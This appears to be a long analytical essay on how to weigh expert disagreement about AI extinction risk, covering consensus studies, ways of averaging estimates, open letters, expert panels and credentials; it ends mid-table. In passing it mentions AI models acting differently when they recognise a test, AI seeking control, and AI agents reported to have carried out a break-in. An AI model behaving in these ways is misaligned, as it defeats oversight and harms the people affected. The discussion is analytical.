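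Social diversity matters because a shared interest can affect every kind of evidence at once. In Miller's hypothetical example, several kinds of studies all find second-hand smoke harmless, but tobacco companies helped to fund every one of them. The studies seem to support each other, but the companies' money explains the agreement better than knowledge does. AI safety researchers aren't paid by anyone with such an obvious interest in one answer, but many of them belong to one community with the same few funders. Their agreement would be better evidence if it included more people who had entered the debate without those ties. Likewise, agreement among people who dismiss the risk wouldn't be much evidence if they all sold chips or AI models.

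A view can do badly on these conditions and still be true. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. This mistake lasted for several unrelated reasons. An eminent scientist had published a paper that seemed to refute the rival theory, that bacteria caused ulcers. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies made money from antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics. The bacterial theory had been true even while most doctors rejected it. So Miller's conditions give a layperson reason not to infer from safety researchers' agreement that the risk of extinction is high, but no reason to infer that it is low.

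### Why nobody can yet count papers, as in climate science

Researchers have measured the consensus on climate change by reading published papers. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes reported on 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003, none of which rejected the view that human activity is changing the climate. She found the abstracts by searching for "global climate change", not the broader "climate change" as her essay stated, according to Science's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005).

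*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) covers 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two people rated each abstract without seeing the authors' names. About two-thirds of the abstracts took no position on whether humans were causing global warming. Of the rest, 97.1% endorsed the claim. When the team asked the papers' authors to rate their own work, the figure was 97.2%.

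The method leaves room for judgment. Oreskes counted 75% of the papers she reviewed as accepting the consensus, because she assumed that papers about the effects of climate change, or ways to limit it, accepted that humans were causing it. Cook and colleagues didn't make that assumption and counted only 28% of nearly the same papers as endorsing the consensus. Neither review found a paper that rejected it. *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) criticizes Cook's team for not testing for systematic differences between raters or explaining how it kept their ratings independent. Authors' ratings of their own papers partly address this criticism, though only 14% of the authors the team contacted replied.

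Counting papers wouldn't yet work for AI extinction, because there is no agreed claim for a paper to support or reject. A paper that put the risk at 1% might count as a warning or as reassurance. The climate researchers were asking about the cause of warming that had already happened, and a paper could support or reject a definite claim about it.

Taking no position would also mean something different in AI papers than in climate papers. A study of warming and fish stocks may leave out the cause of warming because its authors consider it settled, whereas a study of image recognition leaves out extinction because it is about something else. A search for "existential risk" would find more relevant papers, but it would favour authors who were already worried and miss much of the debate, which takes place in blog posts, books and company reports.

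Researchers could count papers on narrower claims, such as whether AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. They could state each claim precisely and collect all the experiments for and against it. Even then, the independence of the experiments would matter more than their number, because a hundred papers that relied on the same faulty test would provide little more evidence than one.

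### Disagreement between equals

The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One thinks each person owes $43 and the other thinks it is $45. Both have done this many times, and they are usually right and equally reliable. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers. On this conciliatory view, someone who learns that an equally competent person disagrees should move towards that person's opinion. On a steadfast view, someone in this position may sometimes keep their own opinion. If one friend has added up the bill correctly, her calculation is still a good reason for her answer, despite her friend's mistake.

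On the strictest conciliatory view, a researcher who puts the risk of AI extinction at 0.1% and an equally competent one who puts it at 25% should end up with the same estimate. The sceptics and concerned participants who argued for two months in 2023 did not. They may have kept to their own views despite considering each other equally competent, or they may not have considered each other equally competent. The second explanation seems likelier, because each group expected to learn most if people like themselves changed their minds.

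Conciliatory and steadfast philosophers both discuss what to do when two equally competent people disagree, but they don't explain how to find out whether two people are equally competent. The friends at the restaurant can remember how often each has been right about earlier bills. Nobody has such a record for AI extinction.

If a researcher treated the other person's answer as a sign of incompetence, she could dismiss anyone who disagreed with her. She could instead set the disputed answer aside and judge the other person on everything else. The philosopher Adam Elga has pointed out that this often fails in complicated disputes, because the two sides also disagree about many related questions. A sceptic who distrusts long theoretical arguments will think less of people who rely on them, and a safety researcher who expects AI to break with the past will think less of people who extend past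 trends. Each may honestly conclude that the other is less competent, even after setting aside their estimates of extinction risk.

When experts disagree, a layperson has no opinion of her own to stick to. She could give both sides equal weight, but that isn't neutral, because it treats them as equally competent.

When experts defer to each other, their published estimates are harder to combine. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton as putting the risk at more than 50% in 2024, but elsewhere he has put it at 10–20%. The higher figure was his personal assessment, so the lower one may partly reflect the opinions of less worried colleagues, though it may also cover a different period. If many experts adjust their figures this way, averaging them counts some opinions more than once, and the experts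 seem to agree more than they do. Survey organisers could avoid this by asking each person for one estimate before taking other people's views into account and one after.

### Combining 0.1%, 3% and 25%

Suppose a reader trusts three experts equally, and they put the risk at 0.1%, 3% and 25%. The median is 3% and the arithmetic mean is 9.4%. To take the geometric mean of the odds, she first divides each probability by the probability that the event won't happen, which gives 1/999, 3/97 and 1/3. The cube root of their product is about 0.0218, which converts back to a probability of 0.0218 / 1.0218, or 2.1%.

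The next table shows how each result would change if one expert gave a different answer or a fourth joined them.

| Estimates | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 3%, 25% | 3% | 9.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.0001%, 3%, 25% | 3% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1%, 3%, 90% | 3% | 31% | 6.1% |
| 0.1%, 3%, 25%, 25% | 14% | 13% | 4.1% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimate. The geometric mean can fall close to zero if one person gives a tiny estimate, even though hardly anyone can tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but in this example it rises from 3% to 14% when a second worried expert joins the group, so it depends heavily on who counts as an expert.

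The arithmetic mean is the right choice if the reader thinks one of the three experts has the correct probability but has no idea which one. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three interpreted the same evidence and their errors are as likely to multiply the odds by a given factor as to divide them by it.

Statisticians sometimes choose a rule for combining estimates by listing properties it should have, but those properties can conflict. If new evidence doubles each expert's odds, the geometric mean of the odds also doubles, as it should, but the odds implied by the arithmetic mean of the probabilities don't. If each expert splits her estimate into extinction by a virus and extinction by other means, the arithmetic means of the two parts add up to the arithmetic mean of the totals, but the geometric results generally don't add up.

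Any kind of average can also be wrong when experts have separate evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and two doctors do different tests. Each concludes from her own test alone that the chance is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the tests are independent, together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both doctors have read the same test, the answer is still 80%. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) likewise gives each independent expert full weight, but divides one expert's weight among those whose opinions are redundant. Experts on AI extinction rely mostly on the same public evidence, so averaging their estimates is more reasonable than treating each one as independent evidence.

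### What follows from the lack of consensus

Waiting until experts agree about the risk, as some people suggest, makes sense only if risks don't deserve attention until there is a consensus, or if disagreement is itself a sign that the risk is tiny. But doubts about the experts apply to the low estimates as well as the high ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is only a one in twenty chance that the right figure is 25%, and that otherwise the risk is zero. Her own estimate should then be 1.25%, or 100 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

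One objection is that somebody predicts the end of the world every year, and nobody should give each of these predictions a one-in-twenty chance of being right. Someone who ignores AI risk therefore needs a reason to put the worried experts' predictions in the same category. They might have such a reason, but disagreement from other experts isn't one by itself.

The idea that disagreement is a sign of ignorance goes back at least to the Roman physician Galen, who thought that philosophers lacked knowledge because, unlike mathematicians, they couldn't agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares apply this idea to AI in *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the lack of consensus shows the field is technically immature. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the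 highest honour in computer science, for the work behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares think that practically every scientist in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that immaturity usually makes a field safer. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a bomb. But AI companies can train ever more capable systems without understanding how those systems work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a world in which physicists grow larger and larger bombs without knowing why they explode, and say that disagreement among those physicists would be a reason to stop.

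Their argument works only if the experts disagree about how the technology works. Much of the dispute is about other things, such as how quickly AI will advance and whether governments will respond in time. Engineers can understand a reactor thoroughly and still disagree about whether a government will regulate it well. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also uneven, because it concerns what would happen in a nuclear war. The matching question about AI is whether a takeover by a hostile superintelligence would be a catastrophe, which few experts would deny. If the project's scientists had been asked how likely a nuclear war was, they might have disagreed as much as AI experts do now.

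Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers can't simply read off which goals a trained system has, which is better evidence that the field is immature than disagreement among experts is. They also say that the disagreement doesn't prove their case. But an immature field may be as bad at predicting disaster as at ruling it out. To argue from immaturity to a ban, one must also think that the people who build a dangerous technology have to show that it is safe, rather than critics having to show that it is deadly. Many people accept this principle for drugs and aircraft, but experts' estimates can't settle whether it is right, because it concerns who should bear a risk.

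Disagreement among experts doesn't show that no estimate deserves any weight, though others conclude that it does. If experts disagree by a factor of 250, as with 0.1% and 25%, most of them must be badly wrong, but they need not be equally wrong. Dismissing every estimate would also require showing that nobody can tell the better ones from the worse ones. Narayanan and Kapoor defend something close to that claim without relying on the disagreement. They argue that forecasters of AI extinction lack past cases, a tested theory and a relevant track record.

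Even if they are right, governments have to decide what to do about AI, and some decisions don't require a precise number. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 25%, the measure would save 200 million lives on average, at $50 each. If the risk is 0.1%, it would save 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each, which is still far less than rich countries regularly spend to prevent a death. But a ban on more capable AI might cost trillions of dollars in lost benefits, and whether it was worth that could depend on which of the two experts was closer to the truth.

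## Open letters and official panels

Politicians and journalists often learn what experts think about AI from signed open letters or from official panels that summarise current knowledge for governments.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other large-scale risks. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as philosophers, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists.

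The sentence contains no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% can both sign it. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose estimates were low, could have signed, since they gave AI the largest share of extra money. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times he had kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

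The signatories agreed only about what deserves priority, but readers easily take such a statement to mean more. The center's own headline was "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and the trade publication CIO Dive wrote that the signatories were equating the risks of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war.

The center's stated aim was more modest. Its preamble said that people find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the center wanted to open up discussion, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). It succeeded, since some of the industry leaders who signed had previously spoken of their fears only in private. Because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, politicians could no longer assume that everyone who worried about extinction was an outsider who didn't understand the technology.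 Company heads can profit from talk of danger, but many of the professors who signed had no AI company to promote.

### Signatures without a denominator

A list of signatures includes only the people who said yes, whereas the organisers of a survey also know how many people they invited. More than 350 people had signed the 2023 statement when it came out. That number is about 0.2% of the 165,226 people who had written AI papers and whose names O'Donovan and colleagues collected for their survey. Most of the others probably never received an invitation to sign, so the absence of their signatures doesn't show that they disagreed.

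Even a complete list of the people invited to sign a letter wouldn't show how many of them agree with it. Suppose 10,000 people receive a letter and 1,200 sign it. If everyone who agrees signs, 12% agree. If only a quarter of those who agree sign, because the rest are busy, cautious or dislike a phrase in the letter, 48% agree. The poll in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates called this risk a global priority can also mislead, but we know what the 40% is a percentage of.

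The number of signatures also depends on publicity. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). On 22 October the institute counted more than 15,000 signatures. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. A change in expert opinion is very unlikely to explain that increase.

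Members of the public could also sign. The signatories included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists in the world, but also religious leaders and Prince Harry. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, plex (2025) suspected that the total included signatures from a campaigning website that checked identities less strictly, though nobody confirmed this. A commenter on the post cited a poll in which 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. That poll is better evidence of public opinion than 50,000 signatures.

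The 2025 statement also calls for a ban, so someone who believes the risk is high could still refuse to sign because she expects a ban to fail, or to leave the technology to whichever country ignores it. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could sign because she fears unemployment or the loss of civil liberties.

### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports. All 1,134 initial signatories worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included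 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By the next day there were 1,224 signatories, and a few days later Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 and named OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the workers wanted tools for slowing down if it ever became necessary, but they were not asking for a slowdown. A researcher who thinks there is a 2% chance of needing such tools may want them as much as a colleague who thinks the chance is 60%.

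The letter probably gained signatures because OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its agents had carried out a break-in that summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that he later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". People who signed that week had recently had the same scare, so the 1,134 signatures were not all independent judgements.

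The letter is still better evidence about insiders than the 2023 statement, in which a few well-known people represented whole companies. More than a thousand employees said publicly that their own industry might need to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees this level of support as a hopeful sign, but he also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. An employee whose chief executive has signed takes little risk by signing too, and may feel some pressure to. The companies could supply the missing denominator by publishing how many of their research staff saw the letter before it came out.

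### What the mathematicians signed

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, using thousands of AI agents in parallel, had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint letter, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. One of the winners, Tao (2026), posted the text on his blog under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

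The medallists wrote that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Companies want to solve famous problems to show what their models can do, whereas mathematicians want to understand why the answers are true. Rushed announcements leave no time to explain new methods or credit earlier work. If machines produce results faster than people can absorb them, students may also lose the problems they learn from.

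The medallists' letter is not about extinction. AI safety researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues the wrong goals, but the medallists used the word for a conflict between companies and a profession. A journalist would be wrong to cite the letter as 25 more experts warning of human extinction.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the letter and accepted that mathematics faces a crisis, but he didn't sign. His main objection, in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers 2026), was to the letter's claim that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding. He thinks some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, and he didn't want to suggest that their temperament, or his own, was wrong. He also feared that the profession might become bitterly divided, and stressed that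 he wasn't joining an opposing camp. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him free early access to models but had never paid him.

People may therefore decline to sign a long letter even if they agree with most of it, and those who sign a short one may agree on little else. The medallists had drafted their letter in about a week, and Tao regretted that they had no time to consult more widely. The postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan fully agreed that mathematics is about understanding, but the letter left him "completely dissatisfied" because it didn't propose to change how universities reward people for publishing results. His reply is in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). By then, more than 7,200 people had signed the letter.

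Another group of mathematicians did write about the danger to humanity. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, urged its president to treat the pace of AI development as an emergency. According to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*, they had seen AI reach the level of the top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject, and thought it "highly likely" that the same systems were comparably strong in areas such as cybersecurity and the development of biological agents. They concluded that people must not dismiss warnings from former AI company employees as "hype".

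These mathematicians could judge the progress in their own field, and they wrote in the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Their letter is good evidence that the companies' claims about mathematics are not just marketing. The inference from mathematics to biology is weaker, because a computer can check a formal proof, but somebody has to grow a pathogen to find out whether a design works. An AI therefore gets much less practice at designing pathogens. The mathematicians also had no separate evidence for the former employees' estimates of extinction risk. They said only that one common reason for ignoring those estimates was mistaken.

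### Sceptical letters and missing names

Sceptics have written letters too. In June 2026 more than 150 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration, telling governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities, according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*. They pointed out that companies have a strong commercial reason to overstate what their products can do. A person who shared this scepticism about capabilities could still fear what later systems might do. Some endorsers also disagreed with parts of the text or expected others to. Christoph Sorger, secretary general of the International Mathematical Union, said when he endorsed it that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics* reports.

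Two months after the 2023 extinction statement, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter calling AI a force for good and not an existential threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it, over three times as many as had signed the extinction statement at its launch. Anyone who judged the question by counting signatures would have had to reverse their conclusion, though neither list showed what share of the profession agreed with it.

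People leave their names off letters for many reasons. No Meta executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the danger, so disagreement probably explains at least his absence. Nobody from Amazon signed either, and we can't tell whether its staff disagreed, needed permission or didn't hear about the statement in time. Tao supported the Royal Society letter but couldn't sign it because he had collaborated with AI companies, as he explains in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (introduction to Green 2026). The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter, but he had signed the 2023 statement.

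A company's absence from a letter can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later it published its own position, in which Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on such models but warned that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

### Two official panels on AI

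The signatories of the 2025 statement wanted a ban until there is broad scientific consensus, but they didn't say who would decide when it had been reached. An official panel seems better suited to this than another letter, because its members have to assess the evidence together and its organisers can record who took part.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, and he leads the team that writes it. About thirty governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominate people to a panel that advises the writers, and outside specialists comment on drafts. The writers decide what goes into the report, so no country can veto a finding. A sceptic may still wonder how far the choice of chair affects the result, since Bengio had signed the 2023 statement and is one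 of the best-known people warning about superintelligence.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Its writers concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They reported that some experts consider such an escape implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe.

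This wording is accurate, but it shows little about how divided the contributors are. A panel in which 95 of 100 members think loss of control implausible and five are worried could publish the same two sentences as a panel that is split evenly. The report describes disagreement in this general way and doesn't give the number of contributors who hold each view. A disclaimer adds that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor or government. A reader therefore can't count its 100 experts as 100 endorsements of its statements about loss of control or anything else.

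The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them from more than 2,600 applicants, seeking expertise in different disciplines and a balance of regions and of men and women. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

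No more than two of the panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an employer. American and Chinese citizens can therefore hold at most four seats, although companies in those two countries build nearly all of the most capable systems. This rule makes it less likely that all the members share the same training, employers and funders, so their agreement would be better evidence. But it also limits how many of them can have worked on the newest models. The panel's mandate excludes military matters, which are part of the argument about extinction, such as the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

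The General Assembly asked the panel for a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe any, the first for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. A rule for balancing regions doesn't determine how the summary should treat a minority opinion. The panel's forty members come from many disciplines and may find it easiest to agree on statements that commit them to very little.

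### The climate panel's procedure

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, has dealt with this problem for much longer. Governments and accredited organisations nominate authors, and scientists elected by the governments choose among the nominees for expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes and experience. Experts and governments then review successive drafts. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors received more than 78,000 comments. The panel published these with the authors' replies, so an outsider can look up an objection and see why the authors rejected it.

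The authors also have to say how sure they are. They rate their confidence in a finding by the strength of the evidence and how much experts agree, and they use some words for fixed ranges of probability, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. If an AI report used this system, its authors would probably have to attach "low confidence" to any estimate of extinction risk, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree. They would also have to explain that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean the risk is low, since readers might confuse the two.

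Governments approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to keep it consistent with the full report. This makes it hard for a government to reject the findings later, but also gives governments power over what the summary contains. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the charts stayed in the full report. If an AI panel adopted line-by-line approval, countries with large AI companies could try to remove sentences that might lead to regulation.

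The climate panel's rules require authors to describe differing views that have significant scientific support. If governments can't reach consensus on a report, any government that disagrees can have its view recorded. The International AI Safety Report gives its writers more independence from governments, but the climate panel's records make it easier for outsiders to trace a dispute.

### Agreed wording and hidden disagreement

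Critics of expert panels object that members who have to agree on a text will drop whatever they can't agree on, which may be what matters most. In 2007 the climate panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. These figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of the great ice sheets, because the panel thought scientists understood it too poorly to estimate. The report stated this omission, but people who saw only the range could easily miss it. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that year that the search for consensus had obscured the more extreme possibilities. Extinction is one of the extreme possibilities for AI, so a panel that published only what all its members accepted might hardly mention it.

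The usual reply is that governments need a common statement of what is known. A minister can't decide between forty essays by experts who disagree, and without an agreed text she can pick whichever expert suits her. This is a good reason to publish an agreed text, but not to publish nothing else. An agreed text can also describe disagreement. In 2013 the climate panel declined to give a best estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and explained that the different kinds of evidence didn't agree on a value. It still gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, which governments could use.

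An AI panel could go further by polling its own members. It would first need to ask about extinction and loss of control separately, set a date for each, and say what members should assume about regulation. Each member could then give probabilities privately, both before and after the panel's discussions. If the panel published the full distribution of answers from both rounds, outsiders could see whether members had disagreed from the start, and whether discussion had changed their minds or only produced wording everyone could accept. Grouping the answers by field would show whether, say, computer scientists and political scientists were worried about different steps.

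For each main conclusion it states in words, the panel could report how many members accepted it as written and let the others publish a short dissent under their own names. It should also report how many people it invited, how many declined, its members' financial interests, and how the writers responded to reviewers. With only 40 members, breaking down answers by field would make some members easy to identify, and one who depends on her government's goodwill might then give a safer answer. Combining small fields into larger groups would reduce that problem but provide less detail.

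Some members would probably refuse to give a probability, for reasons like those of Narayanan and Kapoor. The panel should publish the number of refusals next to the estimates. Otherwise the spread would include only members who think such estimates are worth making, and readers would again not know how many people were asked.

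## How to weigh credentials against other signs of competence

Open letters and official panels usually list people's titles and prizes next to their names. A layperson can easily check these credentials, but scientists with equally good ones disagree about whether AI could kill everyone.

### Two prizewinners who disagree

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice can't check most of their claims, so he suggests five kinds of indirect evidence: the arguments they exchange, the opinions of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are a good test of this list. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, and LeCun once worked in Hinton's laboratory, but Hinton fears extinction from AI and LeCun doesn't.

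A novice can learn something from the experts' arguments even if she can't follow them all. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent leaves several unanswered, she probably knows the subject better. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, because trained debaters and coached witnesses can sound well informed when they aren't. According to International Business Times, Hinton told the BBC that a smarter AI could design "very nasty viruses", cause chaos just by talking to people, or get rid of humans in countless other ways. LeCun has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build AI systems to stay within limits. Hinton answers that a system without that desire might still seek control, because control helps with almost any goal, and he doubts that anyone knows how to make the limits reliable. Each man has replies to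 the other's main points, so a novice who judged them on this basis would rate them about even.

Bengio sides with Hinton, which splits the three prizewinners two to one. Goldman warns against just counting the experts on each side. If a colleague agrees with Hinton 80% of the time whether he is right or wrong, her agreement adds no evidence. It would count only if she were more likely to agree with him when he was right. Bengio has published his own arguments, so his agreement is some evidence, though the three men's ideas and experience overlap a great deal. The surveys of AI researchers also favour Hinton slightly, since a median of 5% or 10% is closer to his estimates than to LeCun's "zero concerns".

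Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. When a university awards a degree or a committee awards a prize, established experts certify that someone has mastered what they consider important. But they can only certify what they are able to judge. The Turing and Nobel committees rewarded work on neural networks and didn't assess anyone's forecasts of human extinction. Hinton has won both prizes and LeCun only the Turing Award, but Hinton's Nobel was for much the same work as his Turing Award.

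Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Only 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations. LeCun runs an AI company, whereas Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which also favours Hinton a little. LeCun was already dismissing the danger before he founded his company, but he worked for Meta for most of that time, so he had an interest then too.

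Goldman thinks a track record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, because a novice can eventually check it. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Hinton and LeCun both kept working on neural networks when most AI researchers had lost interest, and they were right to. But in 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals are still training them. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Neither forecast was about whether AI would harm humanity.

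Goldman's evidence therefore slightly favours Hinton, but not by enough to choose between a 10% risk and a negligible one. Both Hinton and LeCun have called such percentages gut feelings.

### Credentials from other fields

Some of the best-known warnings about AI came from people who were famous for something else. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates soon said he was worried too. In the 2019 article *Exploring expanding expertise*, Vassilis Galanos, who studies the sociology of technology, examined the role that such commentators played between 2014 and 2018. He argues that their prestige let them speak as authorities on AI although they weren't specialists in it, and that their warnings influenced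 public and political debate.

Hawking's work on black holes gave him no special insight into AI, but in 2014 he co-wrote an article about the danger with Stuart Russell, an AI specialist. A reader who had already taken Russell's opinion into account learned little more from Hawking's, much as Goldman's novice learns little from a colleague who follows Hinton. Hawking's fame mainly brought the argument to people who had never heard of Russell.

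In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls experts who judge matters outside their own field "epistemic trespassers." He gives the example of Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a medical treatment. When medical researchers ran studies and didn't find the benefits he had promised, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Trespassers may lack the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it, and their success in their own field can keep them from noticing. Ballantyne concludes that experts should be more modest.

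Ballantyne allows some exceptions. A trespasser may be justified if no specialist in the other field disagrees with her, or if her own skills carry over, as a statistician's might when she examines a medical trial. She may also have good reason to think the other field's methods don't work. Ballantyne accepts that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but dismisses their claims because he considers their methods unreliable.

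A LessWrong post, *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, objects that this last exception convinces only people who already think the other field is worthless. Someone who thinks religion or critical theory is nonsense could use it to dismiss those too. Likewise, a machine learning professor who considers AI safety a pseudoscience could use it to justify not reading safety research, and a safety researcher could ignore her if he thinks her field has no way to study future systems.

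Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that skills and evidence alone don't justify trespassing. A trespasser also has to know how and to whom to defer, which means taking the specialists' opinions and the structure of their debates very seriously. By this standard, a physicist who writes about AI extinction without having read any of the replies to her argument is trespassing badly, even if her mathematics is excellent.

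Ballantyne's account is harder to apply when no single field covers the question. The argument for extinction depends on claims about AI, governments, weapons and more, so anyone who gives a probability for the whole argument is trespassing on some field outside their own. Hinton trespasses when he judges how governments would respond, and a virologist does when she judges what a superintelligence couldn't design. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, the AI critic Gary Marcus extends Herbert Lin's complaint about nuclear weapons to every area that worried AI insiders expect extinction to come from. But this doesn't favour the sceptics, since few of them know those areas either.

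A group can also claim expertise on a question before showing that it can answer it. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a Noahpinion blog post replying to Ballantyne, asks who gets to set the boundaries of expertise. Safety researchers could found journals and degree courses on AI extinction risk and then call everyone else a trespasser, without having predicted anything better than outsiders. Asking who has the relevant skills for each claim is therefore more useful than asking who owns the whole subject.

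### How much a famous warning should change a reader's mind

A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the person would be more likely to give it if the danger were real. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a reader thinks the risk of extinction is either high (20%) or low (0.2%), and gives the high figure a 20% chance of being right. She then hears that a prizewinning computer scientist has warned the public. If she thinks there was a 60% chance he would do so if the risk were high, and a 20% chance if it were low, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Her odds that the risk is high rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 43%. Her overall estimate of the chance of extinction rises from about 4% to about 9%.

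The next table shows what happens if she learns more about how the warning came about.

| Why she heard the warning | Chance of hearing it if the risk is high | Chance if the risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Her new probability that the risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prizewinner gave his honest opinion | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
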